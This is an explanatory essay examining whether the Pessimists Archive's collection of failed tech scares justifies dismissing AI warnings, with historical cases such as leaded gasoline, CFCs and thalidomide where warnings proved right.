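# The Pessimists Archive and the warnings that proved right

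## The archive and the argument drawn from it

The Pessimists Archive is an online collection of old press clippings in which people voice fears about what were then new technologies, such as the bicycle, the telephone and the Walkman. Louis Anslow, a writer and technologist, founded and curates it. Since 2023, several prominent technologists have cited it as a reason to discount warnings about artificial intelligence. Critics answer that a collection of fears that didn't come true can't show what share of fears come true. Some add that a fair number of the fears in it were sound.

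### What the archive holds

The Pessimists Archive states on its About page that it aims to educate people about the history of technophobia (fear of technology) and moral panics. It calls looking back at old fears "the best antidote to fear of the new", and says this should help people debate emerging technologies without panic or "incumbent protectionism", the habit established businesses have of fighting off newcomers. Several organisations support the project "in the name of encouraging and defending technological progress". The project openly takes a side, and this affects which clippings it includes. It doesn't make any single clipping less reliable, since readers can look up the newspaper it came from.

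The main site of the Pessimists Archive groups its clippings by technology, with a short introduction to each list. According to the bicycle introduction, people blamed the machine for insanity, ruined local economies and the loss of women's morals. One of the clippings in that list is a page of the *San Francisco Examiner* from July 1898. According to the telephone introduction, people complained that phones spoil romance and addict people to chatter.

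There is also a podcast, hosted by Jason Feifer, then editor in chief of *Entrepreneur* magazine, who worked on it with Anslow. *The best antidote to fear of the new* (2017), a discussion thread on the community site MetaFilter, lists some of the early subjects: the Walkman, recorded music, horseless carriages, umbrellas, bicycles and chess. Feifer's opinion piece for the *Washington Post*, *Why do we keep panicking over tech?* (2018), gives examples of the material. In 1906 the composer John Philip Sousa worried that mothers with phonographs would stop singing to their babies. A doctor in 1852 described a woman as incurably insane from reading novels, and another in 1896 warned that cycling could displace the uterus.

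Anslow's newsletter has run since December 2020, when the Pessimists Archive (2020) introduced it with the line "Fears about old things when they were new". The newsletter's index lists more than a hundred posts, with titles on sundials, the telegraph, typewriters, photocopiers, beepers, manufactured ice, the saxophone and internet phone calls. None of the titles names leaded gasoline, asbestos, tobacco or CFCs (the refrigerant gases that thinned the ozone layer), which are four of the best-known products that did serious harm. Many posts are roundups of mixed clippings, so titles are only a rough guide to the contents, but none of these four products has its own post.

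Readers noticed the gap early. One commenter in the 2017 thread wrote, "They should do thalidomide or asbestos next." Thalidomide was a sedative that caused severe birth defects around 1960.

### How it entered the AI debate

The newsletter took up AI before its famous admirers did. In *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?*, published in March 2023, McKenzie (2023) asked whether Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who expects advanced AI to kill everyone, was a false prophet like Paul Ehrlich, the biologist who forecast that population growth would cause mass famine.

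Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, brought the archive to a much larger audience with *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023), an essay of nearly 7,000 words published on 6 June 2023. He argued that every new technology that matters has set off a moral panic, and credited "the fine folks at Pessimists Archive" with documenting the pattern. Guzman (2023), in *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will 'eat the world,'*, quoted the essay's attack on "hysterical fear and paranoia" about AI and noted that AI is core to many of the startups in which Andreessen invests. People who cite the essay tend to leave out his concession that "many new technologies have led to bad outcomes" and that "the mere existence of a moral panic" does not mean there is nothing to worry about.

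Feifer had made much the same concession five years earlier, writing of smartphones and social media that "maybe these fears will turn out to be justified," but adding that such fears had a poor track record.

The archive came up in a debate in Toronto about two weeks after Andreessen's essay. Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI* (2023) gives the date as 22 June and the motion as "AI research and development poses an existential threat". Max Tegmark of MIT and Yoshua Bengio of the Mila research institute argued for the motion, and Yann LeCun of Meta and Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute argued against it. Bengio said that AI differs from earlier technologies because it could design and produce improved copies of itself. LeCun replied that people had said the same of computers fifty years earlier. He referred the audience to the archive and recalled the old belief that passengers on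 a fast train would not be able to breathe.

In November of that year Andrew Ng, another leading AI researcher, called the archive "a great website" in a post that the site reprints among its endorsements, next to one from the psychologist Steven Pinker. Ng wondered whether statements about human extinction would appear there too once the alarm "dies down". That is a fair description of how clippings enter the archive, since they are added after the alarm has passed.

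The sociological term "moral panic" fits fear of AI awkwardly. In Stanley Cohen's account, the press exaggerates a minor incident and public figures condemn the group behind it as a threat to society. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) points out that the main voices of catastrophic AI risk are the chief executives, scientists and investors of the leading AI companies, whereas in Cohen's model they would be outsiders. The paper does not defend the fear, and calls its object fictional. But its observation challenges one of Feifer's explanations of technophobia, that an old guard feels threatened, as when dairy farmers disparaged margarine and cab drivers disparaged the umbrella. Many of the people warning about AI sell it. They may have other motives, since Andreessen warned in his essay that rich companies might welcome rules only they could meet.

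### The argument from overestimation

Neither Andreessen nor LeCun set out the inference in steps. Critics have done it for them, and call the result the argument from overestimation:

1. People usually overestimate the risks of new technologies.
2. AI is a new technology.
3. So people probably overestimate the risks of AI.

The argument has a reasonable form. If most members of a group have some feature, and all we know about a new case is that it belongs to the group, then it probably has the feature too. The argument depends almost entirely on the word "usually" in the first premise, which is a claim about a base rate, in this case the share of all public warnings about technology that turn out false.

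A list of examples supports that premise. Andreessen used fire, and LeCun used writing, the printing press, trains and computers. People kept all of these and now regard them as safe enough. A warning against airships as mass transport, or against a food additive that turned out to cause cancer, would be missing from the list because it was right. Critics call this survivorship bias, in which only the cases that passed a test remain in view. Here the test was turning out safe. Survivorship bias is a form of selection bias, the error that arises when the way someone chose the cases makes them unrepresentative of the whole group.

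Feifer more or less states the test in the *Post* piece. The piece concludes that the impact of innovations is "almost never as bad as predicted", based on years of reading old alarms about "innovations now taken for granted". That phrase excludes products that regulators banned or that the public gave up after enough people had died.

Given how the examples were selected, they support only a weaker first premise, that people usually overestimate the risks of technologies *that turned out to be safe*. This is close to true by definition, since any warning of grave danger from a safe technology is an overestimate. The premise applies to AI only if we assume that AI will turn out to be safe, which is what the argument was meant to establish, so critics call the argument circular. Its failure is not evidence that AI is dangerous. An argument that started from airships and followed the same steps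 to conclude that AI will be a disaster would be no better.

Defenders can reply that most technologies are safe, so a list of safe ones isn't so unrepresentative. That may be true, but someone has to show it, and the effort societies put into safety regulation suggests that many products were not safe to begin with. Defenders can also reply that existing law will deal with the harms of AI as they arise. That is probably true of some harms. For example, a lender that must explain why it refused a loan must do so even if an algorithm made the decision. But this is an argument about institutions, and old newspapers provide no evidence for it.

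The best reply is that technologies become safe because people make mistakes with them and then correct the mistakes, and that AI will go the same way. Early engines, for example, caught fire, and engineers learned to build in firewalls and extinguishers. Those who fear the worst from AI doubt that people would get a second try after a large enough mistake, and the clippings can't settle that disagreement.

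### What a one-sided collection can prove

Of 100 past warnings about new technologies, 10 might have been true, in the sense that later evidence confirmed the harm, and 90 false alarms. Or 60 might have been true and 40 false alarms. (These numbers are invented; the next section covers the few real counts.) If a collector searched old newspapers and put 20 false alarms on a website, the website would look the same in either case, because both include at least 20 false alarms. A random sample of 20 warnings would contain, on average, 2 true ones in the first case and 12 in the second.

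| | 10 of 100 warnings true | 60 of 100 warnings true |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms to choose from | 90 | 40 |
| True warnings in the collector's 20 | 0 | 0 |
| True warnings expected in a random 20 | 2 | 12 |
| Chance that a random 20 has no true warning | about 9.5% | about 1 in 4 billion |

Probability theory puts this in one line. The odds on the first history against the second, after seeing the evidence, equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the likelihood ratio:

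P(evidence | first history) ÷ P(evidence | second history)

For the collector's website both probabilities are 1, because the collector would have produced such a display whichever history was real. The ratio is therefore 1, and the odds don't change. If the same 20 false alarms had come up in a random draw, the ratio would be about 370 million, and the visitor could be almost certain of living in the first history. The results differ only because the clippings were picked differently.

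The display rules out any history with fewer than 20 false alarms, so a visitor who thought that newspapers and doctors seldom raise an alarm over nothing has learned something. It doesn't support the rule of thumb that a warning that sounds like those old panics is probably another one. That rule needs evidence that groundless panics outnumber the warnings people wrongly dismissed, such as the ones about tobacco and leaded gasoline. An appeal to human psychology has the same gap. People may well be prone to fear novelty, but they are also prone to ignore problems that would be frightening or expensive to face, and the appeal needs evidence of which tendency is usually stronger.

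People worried about AI make a similar mistake. The computer scientist Stuart Russell likes to recall that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how a nuclear chain reaction could provide it. The story is a reason not to be completely certain that a technology is impossible, but it provides very little evidence about how often experts are wrong when they call something impossible.

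Optimistic predictions about technology are just as easy to collect as pessimistic ones. *Techno-Optimism Archive* (Łukasik, 2026) presents historical press items that promised new technologies would cure major social, political and moral problems. The blogger Laura Michet writes in *Someone collected a bunch of historical techno-optimist news coverage in one place* that Łukasik built it partly in reaction to Anslow's archive. Anyone who took both collections as fair samples would conclude that new technologies almost never do harm and almost never deliver what their backers promise.

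Readers can also use Anslow's collection more modestly, as he may intend, to learn what false alarms look like, even though they can't learn from it what share of warnings are false. Feifer's explanations of technophobia help with this. He says that people expect a new thing to replace the old one entirely, that they mistake a change of form for a loss of substance, and that threatened trades stir up alarm. These are useful things to look for, but each is a sign of a false alarm only if it turns up less often among true warnings, and someone would have to read those as well to find out.

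Anslow does not seem to have answered the selection charge in print, and no title in the newsletter refers to a reply. Tracinski's *Luddite Populism* introduces an interview with Anslow about false nostalgia and the politics of technophobia, but its summary does not mention the charge. The closest thing to a reply is McBride's *New Podcast: The only AI fear to take seriously*. The topics listed for that conversation include how to predict real technological risks more accurately, and the title implies that one fear about AI deserves attention, so Anslow evidently accepts that some risks are real. A second interview by McBride is billed as explaining why "fear-mongers never pay for being wrong", a complaint about incentives that does not address how often they are wrong.

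### Fears that came true

The charge of selection assumes that the fears in the archive were mistaken. The blogger algon33 disputes even that. *the doomers were right* goes through the stock examples and finds that much of what people predicted did happen. Critics of the coffee house feared it would breed revolution, and coffee houses did become meeting places for revolutionaries in France and elsewhere. Machines did put textile workers out of work. Books did weaken the art of reciting long poems from memory, much as Socrates had feared.

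The archive's own subjects provide further cases. In the 2017 MetaFilter thread, several people objected to the episode on horseless carriages, and one cited 1.25 million road deaths worldwide in 2010. Another discussed Sousa, whose fears about recorded music Feifer calls "laughably wrong". The commenter pointed out that Sousa also had a complaint about money, because composers earned royalties on sheet music but companies could record and sell a performance of the same piece without paying them.

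This second objection has weaknesses. Like Anslow, algon33 chose examples that fit the argument, and some of them barely fit. People who feared that the game Dungeons & Dragons would lead children to devil worship were wrong, even though orcs and devils are now acceptable heroes in fiction. algon33 also concedes that books, looms and coffee houses did not bring all the dangers people had warned of, and that their benefits made them "worth it on net". The warnings were often vague and exaggerated, too. People predicted the ruin of society when they could have said, more accurately, that coffee shops would attract rebels.

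Whether an old warning "came true" depends on which of its predictions you check. The weavers who said that machines would take their work were right, but those who said that general ruin would follow were wrong, and a single newspaper column could easily contain both predictions.

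## Warnings that proved right, and how often warnings do

### Leaded gasoline

The fight over leaded gasoline in the 1920s also produced both failed predictions and a well-documented warning that came true. Some of the press coverage resembles the material in the Pessimists Archive.

In December 1921 researchers at General Motors (GM) found that a few grams of tetraethyl lead in a gallon of gasoline stopped engine knock, which happens when fuel ignites too early. People had known since antiquity that lead was a poison. *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* (Needleman and Gee, 2013) recounts how chemistry professor William Mansfield Clark warned the US Public Health Service in 1922 that lead dust would hang low over busy streets. The Surgeon General asked GM about the danger. Thomas Midgley, who ran the research, answered that the company had considered it very seriously, "although no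 actual experimental data has been taken". The fuel went on sale in February 1923.

Most people first heard of the additive in October 1924, when men making it at Standard Oil's Bayway refinery in New Jersey began to hallucinate. *Ethyl* (Kovarik, 2005) describes them cringing from phantoms and snatching at imaginary winged insects. Between five and seven men died, depending on the account, and more than thirty others fell ill. Seven workers had already died at plants in Ohio and southern New Jersey, but no one outside the companies had made the connection. Newspapers ran headlines such as "Mad gas claims third victim" above pictures of workers in straitjackets.

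Reports of a mystery gas that drove men mad resembled claims that bicycles and novels caused insanity, and some contemporaries treated them as the same kind of scare. A *New York Times* editorial of November 1924 contrasted the "scientific view", that the public ran no measurable risk, with the "sentimental" one. Some of the alarm was overdone. Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, told reporters that a faulty car on Fifth Avenue could spread "gas poisoning and mania" among passers-by, which never happened.

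Henderson made a much better prediction in Washington on 20 May 1925, at a one-day conference that the Surgeon General had called after New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned the fuel. Industry speakers argued that leaded gasoline was essential to progress, that the dead workers had been careless and that drivers were safe. Henderson replied that "conditions will grow worse so gradually" that nearly everyone would be using the fuel before the public and the government noticed the poisoning. Alice Hamilton of Harvard, the country's foremost authority on lead, pointed out that a factory can control its dust and asked, "how can you control the whole country?" She also urged the companies to look for another additive. GM and Standard Oil executives insisted that there was no practical alternative, though Kovarik shows from their own papers that they had studied several, including ethyl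 alcohol.

Sales of leaded gasoline stopped while a committee of medical experts investigated its safety. The committee had seven months and examined 252 men, including drivers and garage workers. In January 1926 it found "no good grounds" for a ban, but it warned that wider use might cause slow poisoning that a short study would miss, and said the investigation "must not be allowed to lapse". The fuel went back on sale, and the investigation was not continued.

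Needleman and Gee write that GM and the Ethyl Corporation, its joint venture with Standard Oil, paid for and carried out all the research on the additive for the next forty years. The central figure was the toxicologist Robert Kehoe, whom *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe* (Needleman, 1998) calls the lead industry's designated spokesman. Kehoe compared workers who handled the additive with others in the same plant, found lead in both groups, and concluded that some lead in the body was natural and harmless. Critics objected that the whole plant was contaminated, so he tested villagers outside Mexico City. He found lead in them and in their food and utensils, and took this as confirmation. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson, who had to build an unusually clean laboratory to date the Earth, showed that the level Kehoe called natural was not natural.

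The US phase-out began in the 1970s, partly because lead ruins catalytic converters, and ended in 1986. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded gasoline for cars, stopped in 2021. A conservative estimate in The Nation (2000) was that about 68 million young American children had toxic exposures to lead from gasoline between 1927 and 1987. In 2022, Michael McFarland, Matt Hauer and Aaron Reuben estimated that lead from gasoline had cost Americans alive in 2015 a total of 824 million IQ points, or 2.6 per person. That figure comes from a model built on blood surveys and fuel use, so the exact number deserves some caution, but lead clearly lowered IQ.

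A fear can look groundless for decades simply because nobody independent has checked it. A list of failed scares compiled in 1936, for example, could have included leaded gasoline. That year the Federal Trade Commission ordered competitors to stop criticising the fuel, on the ground that it was "entirely safe".

### Asbestos and tobacco

The first credible warning about asbestos came in 1898, when Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, reported that the dust was injuring workers. In 1930 the British government doctor E. R. A. Merewether and the engineer C. W. Price found scarred lungs in about a quarter of the asbestos workers they examined. Richard Doll tied the dust to lung cancer in 1955, and a South African team linked it to mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs, in 1960. Britain introduced dust rules in 1931, but they covered only part of the industry.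 Britain did not ban the last type of asbestos until 1999, and the United States followed in 2024. The World Health Organization (WHO) estimates that exposure to asbestos at work now kills more than 200,000 people a year.

The moral panic about tobacco came before the medical evidence. Around 1900 American campaigners warned that cigarettes turned boys into criminals, and over the following decades more than a dozen states restricted or banned them, but later abandoned the effort. The German physician Fritz Lickint published statistics linking smoking to lung cancer in 1929. The decisive evidence came in 1950, when large studies in Britain and the United States found that lung cancer patients were far more likely to be smokers than other patients were. Effective measures, such as high taxes, advertising bans and smoke-free workplaces, mostly came after the US Surgeon General's report of 1964.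 By the WHO's estimate, tobacco still kills more than seven million people a year. A collection of the early campaigners' claims would be funny, but it would have badly misled anyone who used it to judge whether cigarettes were dangerous.

### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons are a mixed case. In June 1945, a committee of Chicago scientists led by the physicist James Franck warned the US government in a secret report that an unannounced atomic attack on Japan would set off an arms race and that no monopoly on the bomb would last. Many scientists said much the same in public after the war. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, and by the mid-1980s the world had more than 60,000 warheads.

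Predictions of war did worse. In 1960 the novelist and physicist C. P. Snow told American scientists it was a certainty that some nuclear bombs would go off within ten years if the arms race went on. The arms race went on, but no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945.

It's hard to say why there has been no nuclear war. Governments signed a partial test ban in 1963 and a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons in 1968. Each side also feared retaliation throughout those decades, which strategists call deterrence. There was also luck. In October 1962, Vasily Arkhipov, an officer on a Soviet submarine, reportedly talked his captain out of firing a nuclear torpedo at American ships. All three explanations predict the same outcome, and nobody can observe what would have happened without the treaties or with a different officer on board.

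If the chance of nuclear war were the same every year, *p*, the chance of getting through the 81 years since 1945 without one would be (1 − *p*)^81. That is about 1 in 5,000 for a yearly risk of 10%, 44% for 1%, and 92% for 0.1%. Forecasts of near-certain war were therefore almost surely wrong, but eight decades without nuclear war give only weak grounds for choosing between a yearly risk of 1% and one of 0.1%, even though the difference matters a great deal.

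### Mazur's count

Lead, asbestos and tobacco are hand-picked cases, and so are Anslow's clippings. Estimating how often warnings come true requires a list of warnings chosen without regard to how they turned out.

*Technology and Social Shock*, a 1977 book by Edward Lawless, contains the nearest thing to such a list. His team gathered more than 200 episodes since the Second World War in which news about a technology had alarmed part of the public, and picked 45 for close study. They meant the 45 to be representative but followed no strict rule in choosing them. They left out routine transport accidents, industrial fires, and dangers at work such as mine disasters.

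Allan Mazur of Syracuse University took 31 health alarms from Lawless's cases, dating from 1948 to 1971, and judged each by what scientists had learned in the following thirty years or so. He found 18 true warnings (58%) and 13 false alarms. *Does the Media Raise False Alarms About Technological Risks?* (2004), the notice of a talk he gave at the research institute Resources for the Future, lists thalidomide, asbestos, DDT, oral contraceptives and the flavour enhancer MSG among the cases.

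That is close to the invented history in which 60 of 100 warnings were true, and far from the one in which 10 were. But the sample is small. Even if Lawless had drawn the cases at random, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 41% to 74%. He didn't, and his selection may have biased the share. Well-founded alarms may have stayed in the news longer and left more to study, which would raise it. Leaving out workplace dangers may have lowered it, since the early evidence on both lead and asbestos came from factories.

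If only a tenth of warnings were true, Lawless would have had to pick true alarms about twelve times as readily as false ones. A pool of 200 episodes would have held about 20 true alarms, and he would have had to find at least 18 of them while many were still in dispute, which seems unlikely. It is much easier to believe that alarms too minor to reach his pool were mostly false, but Mazur's count doesn't include those.

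Mazur mainly wanted to find out whether true warnings can be distinguished from false alarms at the start. The best indicator was the source. Alarms that reached the press from scientists doing ordinary research at a recognised institution were true more than twice as often as those from government officials or citizen advocates. Warnings that appeared in isolation were also more likely to be true than those that came during a run of other health scares.

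Warnings that sources or journalists had hyped were true about as often as the rest. This counts against dismissing a warning for its shrill tone, as does the "mad gas" warning, which was shrill but proved right.

These signs have exceptions. In *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of Mazur's book in Resources, the journalist J. W. Anderson points to Rachel Carson's warning about the pesticide DDT. Carson wrote as a citizen rather than a working researcher, and her book came out shortly after a false alarm over cranberries and a true one over thalidomide. Both facts would have counted against her warning under Mazur's signs. Mazur also drew the signs from the same 31 cases they describe, and a pattern in so few cases may not hold in new ones. The 1998 paper that started the fear that the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine causes autism was wrong, even though it had the best of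 Mazur's signs, coming from doctors at a London teaching hospital and appearing in *The Lancet*, a leading medical journal.

Mazur considers false alarms harmful because they waste money, frighten people for nothing, and damage the credibility regulators need for the next real hazard. By his count, more than four in ten alarms were false, enough to fill a collection like the Pessimists Archive.

### The 88 alleged false positives

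The other attempt at counting starts instead with alleged false alarms. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, wanted to test the common complaint that the precautionary principle leads governments to regulate dangers that don't exist. The principle holds that serious possible harm can justify protective action before the evidence is conclusive. The researchers searched the literature, interviewed experts, and found 88 cases that someone had called an overreaction. Hansen and Tickner recount the study for the European Environment Agency in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (2013).

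They define a regulatory false positive as a case that meets two conditions. First, authorities suspected a risk and acted to reduce it, for example with a ban, a restriction or a compulsory label. Second, later evidence showed with at least "high confidence" (defined as 67% or more) that the activity did not pose that risk. Only four cases met both conditions.

| Category | Cases | Why a case belongs there | Example |
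|---|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Evidence of both a hazard and exposure to it | Acid rain |
| "The jury is still out" | 32 | Uncertain or disputed evidence | Mobile phones |
| Unregulated alarm | 11 | No regulator acted | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Too narrow a definition of risk | 7 | Critics looked at one danger and ignored others | Nuclear power |
| Risk-risk trade-off | 6 | Reducing one risk can raise another | Nitrites in cured meat |
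| Regulatory false positive | 4 | Both conditions met | Saccharin |

The United States required warning labels on saccharin in 1977 because the sweetener caused bladder cancer in rats, through a mechanism that most scientists now think doesn't apply to humans. The other three false positives are the long American reluctance to approve food irradiation, the 1976 vaccination campaign against swine flu, and a 1971 decision to plant extra corn in case a blight returned. Flu and blight aren't technologies, so only saccharin and food irradiation are the kind of false alarm the archive collects.

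Hansen and Tickner conclude that false positives are "few and far between" compared with false negatives, the real dangers on which authorities failed to act. Their count of four false positives in 88 cases can't support that, because the 88 were all accusations of overreaction. The list leaves out most warnings that everybody accepts were true and any false alarm that nobody complained about, so it doesn't show how often warnings prove false. Hansen and Tickner also didn't count the false negatives or the precautionary rules that worked. The agency's reports do describe many false negatives, but the editors chose those histories to teach lessons about ignored warnings, a slant opposite to the archive's.

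The definition also excludes some false alarms. Large studies found no link between the MMR vaccine and autism, yet the case doesn't count as a false positive, because health agencies kept recommending the vaccine. That makes sense in a study of regulators, but it would be a serious mistake in a study of warnings, since MMR is about as clear a false alarm as there is, and vaccination rates in Britain fell because of it. But not all of the 11 unregulated alarms were false. One was about the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that gave many women serious pelvic infections.

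The largest category is the most likely to change with time. In 2013 Hansen and Tickner thought the evidence on mobile phones and brain cancer was too thin to settle the question, especially for more than ten years of use. In 2024 Ken Karipidis and colleagues reviewed 63 studies for the WHO and found no link, even among people who had used a phone for ten years or more. A separate review of animal experiments reported tumours in heavily exposed male rats, so a few researchers still consider the question open, but the human evidence now points fairly clearly to a false alarm. The alarm would count as a regulatory false positive only where governments acted on it, as Belgium did when it barred the sale of phones made for small children.

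Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, also attacks the "real risk" category. He argues that Hansen and colleagues called many highly uncertain risks real without evidence of actual harm, for instance by treating regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as measurements. With criteria like these, he says, even a risk that doesn't exist can count as real. He has a point about some cases, such as MSG, whose listing as a real risk would surprise most toxicologists. MSG is one of seven cases that Hansen and Tickner credit to Mazur, who presumably thought it a false alarm.

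So the 88 cases could include as few as 4 false alarms, or as many as 47 if every unregulated alarm and every open question turned out to be one. They still support a narrower finding: people who set out to collect false alarms also collected many true warnings, even if Cox is right about half of the 28 real risks. The biggest source, cited for 28 of the cases, is a collection of "unfounded health scares" by Lieberman and Kwon, and much of the rest comes from other critics of regulation. Their lists of supposed overreactions include acid rain, the thinning of the ozone layer, and lung cancer from second-hand smoke.

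### Morals, minds and manners

Defenders of the archive can fairly reply that both studies deal with dangers to health and the environment, while many of Anslow's clippings are about morals, minds and manners. These include fears about women on bicycles, mothers who stop singing, and telephones that spoil romance. Such fears may well have a much worse record than fears about chemicals, because people get used to new habits and often come to like them, whereas a chemical can poison people whatever they think of it.

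Nobody seems to have counted how often fears about manners proved right, and it would be difficult to do. Mazur could wait thirty years and look up what toxicologists had concluded, but no comparable evidence exists on whether the telephone spoiled romance. Often the predicted change did happen, as with the decline of reciting long poems, and people disagree only about whether it was a loss. The 58% therefore shouldn't be applied to fears about manners. If someone did find that such fears are rarely right, that finding would be just as poor a guide to a warning that a product will kill people.

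## When a warning prevents the harm it predicts

A harm that people feared can fail to arrive for several reasons, and only some of them mean that the warning was wrong:

- The danger never existed. Novels did not drive readers insane.
- The danger existed, but people exaggerated it. Coffee houses did shelter revolutionaries, and society survived them.
- People acted on the warning and prevented the harm.
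- Engineers removed the danger by trial and error, often after accidents.
- The harm has not come yet, or nobody has noticed it. Leaded gasoline still passed for safe in 1936.

The newspaper clipping could be the same in all five cases. To tell which case applies, a reader needs to know what would have happened if people had ignored the warning, and the newspaper could not have reported that.

The third case is a self-defeating warning, whose prediction fails because people acted on it. Such warnings are easy to forget. The historian Bret Devereaux (2024) points out in *Fireside Friday, June 28, 2024* that public discussion focuses on problems that still need fixing, so solved problems drop out of it. His first example is the ozone layer.

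### CFCs and the ozone layer

Thomas Midgley, who put lead into gasoline, also led the work that produced the first CFC refrigerants in 1928. They were neither flammable nor poisonous, unlike the gases they replaced. Manufacturers later used CFCs in spray cans and foam.

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in *Nature* that the stability of CFCs was itself a danger. Almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off chlorine atoms. The chlorine then attacks ozone in a cycle:

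Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The second reaction frees the chlorine again, so one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. Ozone absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light, so a thinner ozone layer would mean more skin cancer. That September, Rowland and Molina estimated that CFC production at the then-current rate would eventually destroy 7 to 13% of the ozone.

The chairman of DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, called the theory "a load of rubbish". His doubt was partly excusable because nobody had yet observed any ozone loss. Official American estimates of the eventual loss varied widely, from about 16% in 1979 to between 2% and 4% in 1984. Some governments acted anyway. Oregon passed a ban on CFC spray cans in 1975, and by 1978 Sweden and the United States had announced national bans. But other uses of CFCs kept growing, and by the mid-1980s world production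 was close to its 1974 level again.

In May 1985, three scientists at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their Halley Bay station had fallen by more than a third, which no one had predicted. In the very cold air over Antarctica, chlorine compounds react on the surfaces of cloud particles, a process that earlier models had left out. The 1974 warning was right about the cause but badly underestimated the ozone loss over Antarctica.

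Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. It required only that CFC production fall by half before the end of the century. Researchers were flying instruments into the ozone hole that month, and two weeks after the signing they announced their strongest evidence that chlorine was causing it. As late as March 1988, DuPont's chairman told US senators that the science did not show a need for dramatic cuts. The company promised to stop production later that month. Amendments to the treaty then required a full phase-out, and the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty, says countries have now phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances.

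*What would have happened to the ozone layer* (Newman, Oman and colleagues, 2009) estimates what the treaty prevented by simulating a world that never regulated these chemicals. The model links chemistry, radiation and air movement, so ozone loss changes temperatures and winds, which in turn change the ozone. Production is assumed to grow by 3% a year, doubling about every 23 years. In the simulation, 17% of the world's ozone is gone by 2020 and 67% by 2065, compared with 1980. The polar holes last all year. By 2060, the ultraviolet light that burns skin has more than doubled in the northern mid-latitudes in summer.

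Other researchers have estimated how much illness such ozone losses would have caused. In 2013 Arjan van Dijk and colleagues estimated that by 2030 the treaty would be preventing about two million cases of skin cancer a year worldwide. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimates that the treaty will prevent a total of 443 million skin cancer cases and 2.3 million skin cancer deaths among Americans born between 1890 and 2100.

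These figures come from models, and the simulation had gaps. *It's official*, a blog post about the 2009 study, notes that the simulation left out how much the extra CFCs, which are strong greenhouse gases, would have warmed the sea surface. A bigger problem is the assumption that people would have watched the ozone disappear for decades and done nothing. They would probably have acted eventually, so the treaty's benefit is what the world gained by acting in 1987 rather than later. That is smaller than the gain over never acting, but it could still be very large. Richard Stolarski, who co-wrote the study, told NASA Earth Observatory that he hadn't expected the treaty to work as well as it did.

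The case for prevention doesn't rest on the simulation alone, because scientists have measured the steps in between. *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, from the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), reports that ozone-depleting substances over Antarctica have declined since about 2000 by a third relative to their levels before the hole. It also gives the recovery dates from the 2022 international assessment. Under current policies, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) schedules the full text of the next assessment for the end of 2026. (NOAA is the US agency for oceans and the atmosphere.)

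The size of the ozone hole in a single year can be a misleading measure of the treaty's success. WMO (2026) ranked the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. The 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring, which NOAA (2026) attributes to an unusually powerful polar vortex, the ring of wind that traps cold air over the pole. With the chemical levels of 2000, it would have been one to two million square miles larger. Devereaux's verdict on the ozone layer, "Fixed!", was therefore premature. The treaty exempts ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use to make other chemicals, on the assumption that only 0.5% escapes. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, put the typical figure at 3.6%, enough to delay recovery in the mid-latitudes by about seven years.

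### Comparing those who acted with those who didn't

There is only one ozone layer, so nobody can compare a protected one with an unprotected one. For some other warnings, researchers can compare a country that acted with one that did not.

The West German company Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as an over-the-counter sedative in October 1957. It withdrew the drug in November 1961, after the paediatrician Widukind Lenz linked it to birth defects. In the United States, the Merrell company applied for approval in September 1960. Frances Kelsey, a new reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, found the safety data poor and was still asking for more when the news from Germany arrived.

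About 5,000 children in West Germany were born with thalidomide injuries, or roughly one in every thousand births over those years. The FDA counted 17 in the United States, where Merrell had handed out samples for trials and some mothers had obtained the drug abroad. Americans were then having more than four million babies a year, so at the West German rate, a single year of normal sales would have injured about 4,000. American doctors might have prescribed the drug less freely, but even a quarter of that number would be about 1,000. East Germany also refused to approve the drug and had very few cases.

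Kelsey's first specific worry was nerve damage. Only later did she ask what the drug might do to a fetus, and she did not predict the birth defects. The comparison supports demanding evidence before sale more than any particular forecast.

That practice has harms that are harder to see. Congress tightened drug approval in 1962, largely because of thalidomide, and the economist Sam Peltzman found in 1973 that the flow of new drugs had fallen by more than half. Some of the missing drugs were surely useless, but patients who died for lack of a good one didn't know that was the reason, and newspapers didn't photograph them.

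The year 2000 bug is a much less clear case. Programmers had saved memory by storing years as two digits, so many systems would read 2000 as 1900. Some people predicted failures of banks, power grids and air traffic control. Organisations spent an estimated $300 billion to $600 billion worldwide on repairs, about $100 billion of it in the United States, and there was very little disruption on 1 January 2000.

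On one reading, the repairs worked. Testers had found real faults in important systems, and some of the faults they missed did harm. For example, a hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 were wrongly told that they had a low risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. A special committee of the US Senate concluded in February 2000 that the effort had averted a crisis.

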